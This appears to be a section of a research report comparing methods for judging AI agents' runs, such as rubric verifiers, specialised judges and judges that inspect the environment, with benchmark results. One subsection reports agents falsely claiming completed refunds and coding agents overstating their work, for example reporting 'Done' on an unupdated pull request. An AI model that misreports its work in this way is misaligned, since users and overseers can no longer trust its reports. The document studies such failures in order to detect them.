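Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the WebVoyager evaluator and WebJudge on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent. In-house experts labelled 140 of the runs, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. These are the results for the outcome verdict, with FP and FN for the false positive and false negative rates:

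| Judge and model | Kappa, internal | FP | FN | Kappa, Browserbase | FP | FN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

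The Universal Verifier has the highest kappa on both sets and almost never accepts a failed run, but it rejects nearly a third of the successful ones. The published rates imply that about 81 of the 140 internal runs (58%) succeeded. With the Universal Verifier's error rates, the measured success rate would be about 40%.

The samples are small. The internal set has about 59 failures, so a false positive rate of 0.01 over three repeats means an average of less than one accepted failure per repeat, and the true rate could easily be a few percent. The Browserbase set has about 17 successes, so the difference between a false negative rate of 0.31 and WebVoyager's 0.18 with GPT-5.2 is roughly two runs.

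Both sets also favour the Universal Verifier somewhat. Its main designer revised it through 32 experiments over three weeks, using the internal set to check its agreement with human labels. The older judges had no such tuning. Annotators gave the Browserbase labels after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. Against the labels they had given before seeing it, the verifier's kappa was 0.39 and its false negative rate was 0.62. Its false positive rate was low against both the earlier and later labels, but the share of good runs it rejects is much less certain.

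### Whether the design or the model does the work

The Universal Verifier used a newer model than the older judges did originally, which could have explained its lead, so the table includes both older judges with GPT-5.2. On the internal set, the upgrade cut WebJudge's false positive rate from 0.22 to 0.07 but raised its false negative rate from 0.33 to 0.57, and its kappa fell. WebVoyager's evaluator improved overall but also rejected many more good runs. The newer model mostly made these judges stricter. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes from its architecture.

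Running the new design on the old models gives stronger support for that conclusion by showing that the design helps even when the model stays the same. With o4-mini in every role, the Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.59 on the internal set, compared with 0.44 for WebJudge on o4-mini, and it had fewer false positives and fewer false negatives. With GPT-4o, it had a kappa of 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's evaluator. But the design alone doesn't bring the false positive rate close to zero, since the GPT-4o version accepted 36% of failed runs.

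The choice of model also affects which errors the pipeline makes. In another experiment, the team kept the rubrics GPT-5.2 had written and changed only the model that applied them. GPT-5.2 accepted none of the failures and rejected 28% of the successes. GPT-5.1 accepted 12% of the failures and rejected 14% of the successes, and its kappa was higher (0.74 against 0.68). A developer who cares more about fair scores than about rejecting every failure might well prefer GPT-5.1.

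The evidence is less clear about which part of the design matters most. The team informally estimates that better rubrics accounted for about half of the gain in kappa during development, but it also credits the way the pipeline scores screenshots. Its ablations swap models instead of removing steps, so they can't separate the effects of the two.

### Splitting the questions instead of the evidence

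In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide the judging by type of fault. GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Several specialised judges read the same trace, and each looks for one kind of fault, such as choosing unsuitable tools, calling tools incorrectly, departing from the plan or reasoning inconsistently. The traces come from TRAIL, and many were too long for the judge model, so the team used ordinary code to remove repeated copies of the conversation history. This takes little compute and doesn't require a model to decide what is relevant.

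On 59 web-research traces with 281 labelled errors, the specialised judges together caught 267. TRAIL's single judge caught 151, or 154 when it also received a description of how the agent system was built. The specialised judges correctly located 241 errors, compared with 138 for the better version of the single judge. Their advantage was largest on minor errors, where they caught 81% and the single judge caught at most 30%.

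Splitting up the questions may account for only part of this. The specialised prompts included one or two worked examples from similar traces, whereas the team added only the system description to the single judge's prompt. A fairer control would give the single judge the same examples. Custom instructions clearly mattered, since the judge for logical consistency caught 58% of the errors in its category with a generic prompt and 84% with a tailored one.

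Using more judges also makes a false alarm more likely, as does giving a single judge a long list of requirements. If each of six judges independently flags 10% of clean runs, 47% of clean runs get at least one flag. In the study, the precision of the individual judges ranged from 0.37 for plan quality to 0.88 for tool calls. Jia and colleagues say that some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the TRAIL annotators had missed. That is plausible, but it leaves the true precision unknown.

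The figure of 267 also depends on people's decisions about whether a judge's comment matched a labelled error. When a model made those decisions under a stricter standard, the tool-calling judge's coverage fell from 96.9% to 78.6%. Most of the team works at Snowflake, a data company, and one of the agents they tested in the same study is a Snowflake product. The evidence is good enough to recommend specialised judges for debugging, where a developer can check each flag and dismiss the bad ones. It is less clear whether they would improve a pass-or-fail verdict, because the comparison with the single judge didn't test that.

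### When selection adds little

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that which screenshots a single-call judge gets has little effect on its accuracy, which suggests that choosing the right ones is not the main difficulty. The paper tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled runs from websites, phones and desktop computers. The standard prompt contained the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, plus the last five screenshots. Using the last three instead, or the first and the last two, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Varying the number from one to sixteen changed each judge's accuracy by two or three points, with no trend.

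Removing the text lowered performance by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing the screenshots flipped 5–7% of verdicts, no more than the 6–9% that flipped when the same judge ran again on the same input with some randomness in its sampling.

These results don't rule out a benefit from better selection, because every variant chose screenshots by their position in the run, not their relevance. Another possible explanation is that the judges relied on the agent's account and made little use of the images. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances of unfinished tasks outnumbered wrong rejections three to one. A pipeline that checks claims against screenshots, one criterion at a time, is designed to address this weakness.

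A direct comparison gives staged judges only mixed support. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, ran a single-call judge and two staged ones on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. CUAJudge derives a checklist from the task and checks it against sampled screenshots in one call. OS-Themis divides the task into ordered milestones, checks them and then reviews the result. The comparison used the OSReward runs and a subset of 284 hard ones:

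| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Balanced accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Balanced accuracy, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 82.2% | 83.1% | 57.4% | 64.8% |
| CUAJudge | 83.7% | 82.6% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| OS-Themis | 80.2% | 79.8% | 65.7% | 63.2% |

On hard runs, both staged judges score considerably higher on plain accuracy but slightly lower on balanced accuracy. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge can raise its plain accuracy just by rejecting more often. A judge that rejected everything would score about 70% on plain accuracy, higher than any of the three judges. The staged judges seem to be stricter but no better at telling success from failure.

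Both pipelines did better on recorded runs from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, where balanced accuracy rose from 73.7% with a single call to 78.2% and 79.0%. On WebArena, CUAJudge gained about two points and OS-Themis lost more than five. Using a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't help on the hard runs either, where balanced accuracy fell to 58.4% for CUAJudge and 61.1% for OS-Themis. The VeriCUA paper tested these judges as rivals to its own, which explores the recording freely, and did not include the Universal Verifier. Still, the results suggest that adding stages isn't enough, and that details such as how a pipeline writes its criteria can determine whether it helps.

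Whether a judge needs to select evidence also depends on how much input its model can take. The judge in *OSWorld-Pro* sends a single request that can hold hundreds of screenshots and about 500 megabytes of data. *OSWorld-Pro* reports getting this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. A judge built on one of those models doesn't have to select screenshots, but with most models, a long visual run has to be reduced before the judge can read it.

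### What selection can't recover

Every selection step can discard the decisive evidence. Suppose the relevant screenshot reaches the final call with probability $s$, and the final call then recognises the failure with probability $q$. The pipeline catches the failure with probability $sq$, which is 81% if both are 0.9. A single call that reads everything has $s = 1$, so the pipeline does better only if a shorter input improves the final judgement by more than the selection step loses. Selection may gain little on a ten-step run, but on a run of several hundred steps a single call can miss so much that even imperfect selection is worthwhile.

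Selecting evidence can't help if the necessary evidence was never recorded. For example, an agent might type the correct third-quarter figures into the budget workbook, forget to save it, and attach the file on disk to the email. Every screenshot of the workbook would show the right numbers, but the finance team would receive the old ones. A relevance score would pick out the clearest view of the correct figures, which would make the wrong verdict look better supported.

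The Universal Verifier has rules for some kinds of missing evidence. If an agent reports that a business has no online booking, and none of the pages the agent visited shows any, the judge accepts the inference. If an agent names the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions, the judge marks an omission. Applying these rules requires background knowledge of what should exist. The judge's background knowledge includes the conference's second division, but not which version of a workbook was on a particular disk.

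Missing evidence isn't rare. On recorded runs from WebArena, the exploring judge that Sun and colleagues built for VeriCUA could not judge the task from the recording in 23% of cases and fell back on the verdict from an initial single call. Some of these cases may reflect the judge's strict rules of evidence, which require several passes over the recording to agree, so 23% is only a rough measure of how often recordings are incomplete.

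Sometimes a developer can add the missing evidence before the judge starts. PaperBench copies each submission to a clean machine, runs its code there, and gives the judge the new log and output files. This makes it easier to tell results the code produced from results the agent typed in by hand. The rerun is possible because every submission must include a script that reproduces its results, which a budget workbook doesn't have.

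## How does a judge inspect the environment?

A judge that inspects the environment checks the claims in the agent's closing report against the environment itself. For example, if an agent emails the budget workbook without saving it first, the judge can open the attachment in the sent message and find the old figures.

### Why an agent's report needs checking

Agents often report success after failing. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests and a script compares the final state with the correct one. Of the 1,730 runs that failed, 616 (36%) ended with the agent claiming to have completed something, such as a refund. Each failed run was labelled based on the wording of the agent's last message, so the 616 could include runs where the agent did cancel a booking but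 then charged the wrong fee. People who reviewed 200 of the failed runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

The rate was 47% of failures in the retail tasks but 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani suggests that independent checking may suppress false claims, though one domain is weak evidence.

Coding agents also overstate their work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) labels 235 claims, or 69.3% of those it classifies, as overstated success. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to a new branch in the main repository and reported "Done". The pull request it was supposed to update tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy, so it was not updated. Another agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings.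 The page still requested 100 at a time because its search code bypassed the default.

Inaccurate self-reports accounted for about 23% of the misaligned episodes in 20,574 coding sessions from ordinary use, according to an analysis by Tang and colleagues cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

### Which facts a fuller log would capture

In some cases, better logs are a simpler solution than giving the judge access to the environment. The tau2-bench transcripts already contain the agent's tool calls and the replies, so a careful reader could often tell that the agent never issued the refund. The judges that Advani tested still did badly. He measured how often a judge rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing. Five models with five prompts never scored above 0.65, even when they were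 also given the official task specification.

Advani attributes the failures to confident closing language that misleads the judges. This is probably part of the cause, because the judges rated runs with such language as more complete whether or not the agent had succeeded. But one prompt included only the user's requests and the tool outputs, with nothing the agent wrote, and it didn't score above 0.65 either. A simple classifier trained on the words in labelled runs scored 0.83 on new tasks, so the transcripts contained a signal that the judges weren't using. These failures are therefore a weak argument for state access, because a better judge might avoid many of them using the same transcripts.

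The case for access depends on the fact in question:

| Fact | Could a fuller log supply it? |
|---|---|
| Whether a total is a live formula | Yes, if the log records what the agent wrote to each cell |
| The final row in a database | Usually, from the write calls and their replies, unless another process changed the row later |
| How a finished slide looks | Only if someone renders the slide and adds the image |
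| Whether an email went out | The mail server's acceptance, yes; a bounce that arrives after the run, no |
| Who belongs to the Finance group | Only if the agent looked it up |

A more detailed log mainly helps a judge check what the agent did, and it still leaves out anything the agent never looked at, such as the search code that kept requesting 100 results. Someone could export the whole environment into the log, which is feasible for one workbook but hardly for a company's mail system.

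*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that partly fit this pattern. A judge that read the full transcript but couldn't open the finished files was wrong on 6% of criteria about literal values and 17% of those about visual presentation. A judge that could open the files was still wrong on 16% of the presentation criteria, so access to a layout evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will assess it correctly.

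### The first agent-as-a-judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, October 2024) introduced the name and the idea with an agent that grades software written by other agents. The paper also introduced DevAI, a set of 55 small AI-development tasks with 365 requirements in total, some of which depend on others. For example, one task asks for a script that hides text in images, then for images of a certain size, then for images that hide the word "FUTURE", and each step needs the one before it.

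Three coding agents (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands), all running on GPT-4o, attempted every task. Three experts then graded the results. Pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of the requirements, so all three debated until they agreed.

The first version of the judge had eight modules:

- *graph* mapped the project's files and their dependencies
- *locate* found the file that a requirement referred to
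- *read* opened it, in any of 33 formats
- *search* looked for relevant code
- *retrieve* pulled relevant passages from long texts such as the transcript
- *ask* decided whether the requirement was met
- *memory* stored earlier verdicts
- *planning* chose the next actions

The team kept five of the modules and dropped planning, search and memory. Planning was unstable, and search added little because the projects had only a few hundred lines of code. Memory made the verdicts worse, since one wrong verdict could influence the next. You et al. cite the memory module as a cautionary example.

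The table below shows how often each judge matched the experts' consensus when it had no access to the recorded run. The first row is calculated from the share of requirements that the experts marked as met.

| Judge | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything unmet | 78% | 55% | 57% |
| Language model without the modules | 84% | 65% | 60% |
| Agent-as-a-judge | 89% | 84% | 90% |
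| Individual experts, on average | 89% | 85% | 86% |

On OpenHands, the plain language model did barely better than a judge that always answers no. When the team added the modules one at a time for that agent, agreement rose from 65% with *ask* alone to 76% with the graph, 82% with file reading and 90% with *locate*, while *retrieve* added nothing. Most of the improvement came from finding and opening the right files, though each module's measured gain depends on the order in which the team added them.

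The judge graded everything in about two hours for $30.58, nearly 98% less time and money than the experts. They spent 86.5 hours, including 28.5 hours of debate, which would cost $1,297.50 at the assumed wage of $15 an hour.

These figures are mainly of historical interest because the tasks were small, the models are old, and none of the modules ran the code the agents had written. Dücker and colleagues also classify this judge as a workflow, because its developers fixed the order of the steps. In this report's narrower usage, it is a staged judge that can read the workspace. Later designs let the judge choose its own checks.

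### Getting hold of the final state

The simplest way to give a judge the final state is to keep the environment after the agent stops and start the judge inside it. If only the recording survives, the developer has to rebuild the state by rerunning the recorded actions. Shi and colleagues rebuilt states this way on a local machine for files and databases, and on separate cloud machines for office tasks. They kept only the office tasks that ended in the same state each time, dropping the rest, such as tasks in which feedback windows popped up.

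Rebuilding needs a test of its own. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a method for recovering a coding agent's workspace from a recorded run. It repeats each tool call in the rebuilt workspace, and a model compares the new result with the recorded one:

$$m_t = \text{Judge}_{\text{replay}}(u_t, i_t;\, a_t, o_t) \in [0, 1]$$

Here $u_t$ is the tool, $i_t$ its input, $a_t$ the replayed result and $o_t$ the recorded result. Identical results score 1, and the score falls as the results differ more. Low scores point to a missing file or a wrong setting, which repair agents fix before replaying the run.

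A perfect score means that every call gave the same result as before. The score doesn't cover files and records that the agent never touched, since no call tested them. This is a serious gap because a judge may need to check exactly those files and records. For example, a rebuilt office could reproduce the whole workbook run and still have the wrong people in the Finance group.

### Letting the judge choose its checks

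Dücker and colleagues at Handshake AI built Gandalf, an open-source judge. They started with an early set of criteria for grading investment-banking tasks and used language models to sort the criteria by what a judge has to do. This gave them nine kinds of check, such as recomputing a figure or tracing a value from one sheet to another. They drew three design principles from these nine kinds.

In *reactive verification*, the judge decides what to open and run as it goes along. Two criteria of the same kind can require different files and tools, so a developer can't write one procedure for both. For example, a criterion in the documentation for *Gandalf the Grader* asks for a sensitivity table built with Excel's Data Table feature or an equivalent formula array. The judge has to find the table, look at how its cells work, and decide what counts as equivalent.

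With *environment alignment*, the judge runs in the same environment as the agent, with the same files, software libraries and tools. Converting a file to text or an image removes properties that six of the nine kinds of check depend on, such as formulas and links between files. Gandalf has a command line and a file editor, and can use the environment's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software.

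*Domain guidance* covers knowledge that the criteria leave out, such as which accounting entries should be negative. A developer writes it once for a whole set of tasks and keeps it separate from the rubric.

At the start of a grading session, the judge receives the task, the criteria, the agent's final message and any guidance. It doesn't see how many points each criterion is worth. For each criterion, it must return met or unmet, its reasoning, and the evidence it checked, so that a person can repeat the check. One session usually covers many criteria, so the judge doesn't have to reopen the same workbook for each.

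The session ends when the judge finishes, reaches 500 steps, or runs out of time, or when the harness detects that the judge is stuck. On the banking tasks, the time limit was five minutes per criterion, up to 29 minutes in total. If some verdicts are missing or unreadable, Gandalf retries only those criteria. If any are still missing, it withholds the score for the whole run.

Otherwise it calculates

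$$r = \min\!\left(1,\ \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}\right)\right)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if criterion $i$ is met and 0 if not, and $w_i$ is its weight. Weights can be negative, so a rubric can deduct points for something harmful. There is no verdict for "can't tell", so a judge that has looked everywhere without finding an answer still has to choose.

### Keeping the judge away from the evidence

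A judge with a command line could overwrite the file it is supposed to grade. To prevent this, Gandalf starts only after the agent has stopped, works on a temporary copy of the workspace, and runs under a separate user account with narrow permissions. Copying the workspace doesn't protect a calendar or a message store elsewhere, so on a set of personal-assistant tasks the judge also couldn't use any tool action that would change an application's data. On the banking tasks, the judge had 15 read-only tools that drew on a fixed snapshot of the data.

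The team's own experiment only partially supports the three principles. They switched the MCP tools and the guidance on and off, separately and together, and found no detectable difference in F1, though the guidance made the judge slightly stricter. One likely reason F1 didn't improve is that the agents had already saved the market data they retrieved, so the judge could find it in the workspace. Many criteria also stated the expected value.

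Every version in that experiment could still open the files and choose its own checks, so the experiment doesn't test whether those abilities matter. Gandalf did better overall than the other judges on the banking tasks, but that comparison is between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of those abilities either. Handshake also built both Gandalf and the test.

### Probing a live screen

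Some settings are easiest to check on screen. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes VAGEN, a judge for agents that operate desktops and phones. On desktops, it can look up any screenshot from the run, run shell commands and Python code, and click and type in the live interface. On phones, it can use only the screenshots and the interface.

Before VAGEN starts judging, another model summarises each step of the run. The summary records what was on the screen and what the agent did, but omits the agent's plans, which may contain mistakes. VAGEN starts with the evidence that takes the least work to check, the summary and the last screenshot, and stops if they are conclusive. If not, it looks at earlier screenshots, and it probes the environment only if those are also inconclusive. It has at most 30 steps and gives its verdict with low, medium or high confidence.

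In one run, an agent was asked to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. It opened the notification panel and clicked the switch, but the panel closed and the next screenshot showed only the desktop. The agent reported success. VAGEN found nothing conclusive in the recorded screenshots, so it looked at the live screen and noticed a notification that Do Not Disturb should have hidden. After first opening the wrong menu, it found the right panel and saw that the switch was off. It confirmed this with shell commands and marked the run as failed with high confidence.

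The team tested VAGEN on 361 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the OSWorld desktop benchmark. Two agents attempted the tasks, one using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other using UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much weaker model. Every judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are their accuracies against labels that people had corrected:

| Judge | Claude's runs | UI-TARS's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single call with all the actions and the last 15 screenshots | 84.7% | 85.3% |
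| ProRe, an earlier judge that relies mainly on probing | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| VAGEN | 92.9% | 93.4% |

On Claude's runs, VAGEN's lead over the single call was about 30 of the 361 tasks. On AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark, its lead over ProRe was under two points for both agents. Cui and colleagues think ProRe did better there because the environment is simpler.

The human labels matter because the benchmark's scripts had wrongly failed 34 of Claude's runs. In one, the agent correctly named a photo "Mount Huashan", after Mount Hua, but the script's list of accepted names didn't include that version. VAGEN's accuracy was 83.1% against the uncorrected script labels.

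The team also removed tools from VAGEN to see which ones mattered, using the script labels and Claude's runs. Without access to the environment, VAGEN's accuracy fell to 78.5%, almost the same as the single call's 78.1%. Searching the recording therefore added very little, while access to the environment added nearly five points. VAGEN also took fewer steps without that access (6.4 on average instead of 17.4), so some of the difference could come from the extra steps.

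Removing only the ability to click and type lowered accuracy to 79.4%, while removing only the shell and Python lowered it to 82.0%. The larger drop from losing clicking and typing is a little surprising, because commands seem like a more direct way to check a setting. It may have occurred because the results of some desktop tasks are easier to recognise on screen than to look up.

VAGEN's judge stops early if the last screenshot is convincing enough, and then it never inspects the environment. It could therefore wrongly pass the unsaved workbook, because the screen shows all the right figures.

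### Grading the workbook twice

Suppose the agent in the workbook task copies the third-quarter figures and a total from the attachments and pastes them into cells C4 to C15. The paste overwrites the formula in C15, which should add up the cells above it, with a number. The agent saves the workbook, emails it to the Finance group, which still includes an outside consultant from an earlier project, and reports that everything is done.

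The rubric has four criteria. A single-call judge reads the transcript, while a judge that inspects the environment has a copy of the workspace and can read the mail system and the staff directory.

| Criterion (weight) | Judging by transcript | Judging by inspection |
|---|---|---|
| The figures are correct (2) | Compares the pasted figures with the attachments. **Met** | Reads C4 to C14 in the saved file and compares them with the attachments. **Met** |
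| Totals are still formulas (2) | Sees the right total in the last screenshot. **Met** | Reads C15 and finds a plain number. Changes C4 in a scratch copy, recalculates, and the total stays the same. **Unmet** |
| The agent emailed the saved version (1) | Sees a save, then an attachment, then a send. **Met** | Downloads the attachment from the sent message and compares it with the saved file. They are identical. **Met** |
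| The email went to the finance team only (3) | Sees "Finance" in the recipient field. **Met** | Looks up the group's members and finds an address outside the company. **Unmet** |

Under Gandalf's formula, a judge that reads only the transcript would score the run 8 out of 8, or 1.0. If the judge also inspected the environment, it would score the run 3 out of 8, or 0.375, and the user would learn that an outsider has the budget.

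The transcript judge could have avoided one of its two mistakes. The log shows that the agent pasted into C15, and a careful reader might have realised that a total belonged there. But the judge could not have known about the consultant, because the agent never opened the member list.

Inspection depends just as much on what the judge can access. If it had been able to open the files but not the staff directory, it would have had to trust the group's name too. It also needs the scratch copy, because testing a formula can mean changing an input, and the judge shouldn't change the original workbook.

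### What can go wrong

Many environments are hard to preserve or rebuild. Cui and colleagues note that saving and restoring a virtual machine is slow and takes a lot of storage, while repeating the recorded actions can produce a different result. Their set of 361 desktop tasks excludes those that use Google Drive. Replaying a run can also have side effects. For example, repeating the workbook run against a real mail server would send the finance team a second copy. The published results come mostly from environments that researchers could contain, and an ordinary office is harder to contain.

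Websites change between the run and the grading. Shi and colleagues left out shopping and travel searches because prices, ratings and addresses change quickly. An agent might correctly report a fare of $240, and a judge that looks an hour later might find $265 and reject the run. A saved copy of the page avoids this, but someone has to save it during the run. The Finance group has the same problem. If an administrator removes the consultant before the judge looks, the member list will no longer include the consultant, and only a history of changes would show who received the email.

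Other events leave no trace in the final state. For example, an agent might email a draft to the whole company and then delete it from the sent folder. This is a good reason to also give an inspecting judge the transcript, which Gandalf had on the banking tasks.

A judge can also alter what it grades. Opening an unread email may mark it as read, and saving a workbook changes its modification date. Clicking is riskier. In the Do Not Disturb case, VAGEN opened the panel that contained the switch, and a stray click could have turned the setting on, making the agent's false report true.

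Cui and colleagues tested a read-only mode, partly so they could check the same environment several times in a row and take a majority vote. They enforced it with prompt instructions and a second model that reviewed the judge's actions. Accuracy was only slightly lower without the restriction, which suggests that the judge rarely changed important evidence. But these safeguards are much weaker than Gandalf's separate account and restricted tools, because the judge can still change the environment if both models misjudge an action. Cui and colleagues recommend running such judges in a sandbox with limited permissions.

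## Does giving the judge tools make its verdicts more accurate?

Two benchmarks from 2026 each ran the same models as judges with and without tools, with different results. In AJ-Bench, published in April, tools clearly improved both of the models that Shi and colleagues tested in full. In AgentHorizon, published in October, Lù and colleagues found that tools helped one leading model a lot, made almost no difference to another, and made a third worse. With their tools, AJ-Bench's judges could query the files, databases and documents that the agent left behind, while AgentHorizon's could only open stored screenshots and logs.

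### Tools that reach the final state

AJ-Bench has 155 tasks and 516 runs. On web research tasks, the judge can use a browser to check the items in a written answer. On data tasks, it has tools for a rebuilt file system or Postgres database, and on office tasks it works on a live desktop with the slides, document or spreadsheet open. Shi and colleagues give the example of a question about the date of the latest version of a technical report, which the agent answered with 9 August. The single-call judge couldn't confirm that date, but the judge with a browser opened the page and found that it was 19 September.

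The team tested 13 models with a single call but could afford full tests with tools for only two, GPT-5 mini (at its low reasoning setting) and DeepSeek-V3.2. Balanced accuracy follows from the two published error rates:

| Judge | F1 | Failures accepted (FPR) | Successes rejected (FNR) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every run | 67 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, single call | 59.0 | 37% | 42% | 61% |
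| GPT-5 mini, tools | 72.4 | 26% | 29% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, single call | 64.5 | 38% | 33% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, tools | 77.3 | 34% | 15% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, single call | 75.1 | – | – | – |

(All the figures are plain averages over seven types of task, so the 24 runs on Word documents count as much as the 156 on in-depth web research.)

The top row is calculated from the share of successes in each task type. A judge that accepts everything gets a higher F1 than either model did with a single call, so F1 is a poor guide to how much the tools helped. But balanced accuracy also rose by 10 to 12 points, so the improvement isn't an artefact of the metric.

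Most of DeepSeek's improvement came from rejecting fewer successful runs. It still accepted about a third of the failed runs, including 49% of those on file tasks and 57% of those on Postgres tasks, where it could have queried the database.

With tools, DeepSeek scored higher than Gemini 3 Pro did in a single call, but GPT-5 mini scored lower. This only partly supports Shi and colleagues' further conclusion that tool-using judges built on weaker models consistently outperform the best single-call judges. DeepSeek's lead over Gemini comes entirely from the office tasks, where its average F1 was 80.5 against 74.2. On web research, files and databases, Gemini averaged 75.7 without tools and DeepSeek 75.0 with them. The paper doesn't report results for Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so it is unknown how much they would have raised its score.

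AJ-Bench gave four other models a smaller test, on three of its seven task types, and tools raised F1 in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, where F1 fell from 69.8 to 62.7. Tools therefore improve F1 fairly consistently in AJ-Bench, but the size of the gain varies.

### What the single-call judges were missing

The gain was largest on slides, where GPT-5 mini's F1 rose from 45.1 to 76.3. On Postgres, it rose only from 65.5 to 67.3. Some of this contrast comes from using F1. In balanced accuracy, GPT-5 mini gained 18 points on slides and 4 on Postgres, while DeepSeek gained 17 and 9.

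The rest probably comes from what the single-call judge was given to read. A database log usually contains the agent's queries and the replies, so much of the evidence is already in the prompt. But on office tasks, the prompt has one slot for the instruction and one for the trajectory, and the trajectories the paper prints are text logs of clicks and drags, so the single-call judges seem to have had no view of the screen.

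In one run, an agent had to drag a picture across a slide, but the log doesn't record what was under the pointer. The judge with tools opened the accessibility tree recorded at the first step and found the picture at a horizontal position of 364. In the tree recorded after the drag, the picture's left edge was at 930, past the slide's centre at about 834. The judge also clicked on the picture in the live document, but the recorded trees already showed where the picture had moved, and the researchers could have included them in the single-call judge's prompt. Some of AJ-Bench's largest gain therefore comes from information missing from that prompt, which a fairer baseline would have included.

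A judge can still get the verdict wrong after it has found the evidence. On file tasks, the team attributes about 56% of DeepSeek's errors to misreading what a tool returned and 37% to drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. Failing to use a tool, or using the wrong one, accounts for only about 7%.

In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code, where one layer had the wrong input size. The agent changed something unrelated. The judge read the whole file and spent a great deal of effort tracing the consequences of the agent's edit, but it never checked the layer sizes. In another case, the task was to move all files with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge compared every file, found seven pairs, and saw that one copy of each was still in the main folder. It considered whether "all files" included both copies, decided that leaving one behind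 was defensible, and passed the run. The benchmark's script requires both copies to move. (I would call that a disagreement about the instruction as much as a judging error, and no amount of inspection would resolve it.)

Giving the judge more turns improved F1, mostly when the limit had been very low. More reasoning improved it less reliably. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek did no better with its thinking mode on.

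The harness also affected the scores. The team repeated part of the experiment with ReAct, a format that requires the model to write out its reasoning before each action. They describe both harnesses as consistently better than a single call, but on broad web searches GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 with ReAct and 60.8 with no tools. On slides, DeepSeek did better with ReAct, scoring 95.2 compared with 83.1 with the original harness. Differences like these are hard to interpret with only 42 slide runs. DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval for slides with the original harness runs from 67 to 99, and it reflects only the variation between three repeats on the same runs.

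### Tools that search a recording

AgentHorizon asks a harder question about much longer runs. Its 1,373 items have a median of 121 steps, and the failures come from a swap. An annotator writes two similar requests, A and B, which differ in a requirement that affects success, and then records both tasks:

| | Recording of A | Recording of B |
|---|---|---|
| Request A | Success | Failure |
| Request B | Failure | Success |

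Each failure is competent work on a slightly different request. In one pair, the mismatched recording shows the project work done in Trello but the update posted to the wrong Slack channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted this recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it.

The 425 pairs gave 850 candidate successes and 850 candidate failures. Reviewers kept all the failures but dropped 327 of the successes because of doubts they couldn't resolve.

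A control experiment confirms that the recordings alone don't reveal whether a run succeeded. When Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, received recordings without the requests, it labeled about 99% of both the successes and the failures as successful. The judge therefore has to compare the details of the request with those of the run. This is a good test of attention, but it leaves out the loops, crashes and gradual drift that also make real agents fail.

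The single-call judge received the action and a screenshot for every step, with each screenshot reduced to 512 by 332 pixels. The tool-using judge started with only the location of the files and had to choose what to open. These are the balanced accuracies of the eight models that Lù and colleagues tested both ways:

| Model | Hard items, single call | Hard items, tools | Easier items, single call | Easier items, tools |
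|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 84.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 88.4% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 53.6% | 52.1% | 75.3% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 92.7% | 90.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 86.6% | 87.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 46.5% | 49.4% | 72.6% | 69.9% |

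GPT-5.5 with tools scored highest on the hard items, but it was the only model whose score on them rose by more than three points with tools. Without tools, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model did as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro and much better than GPT-5.5.

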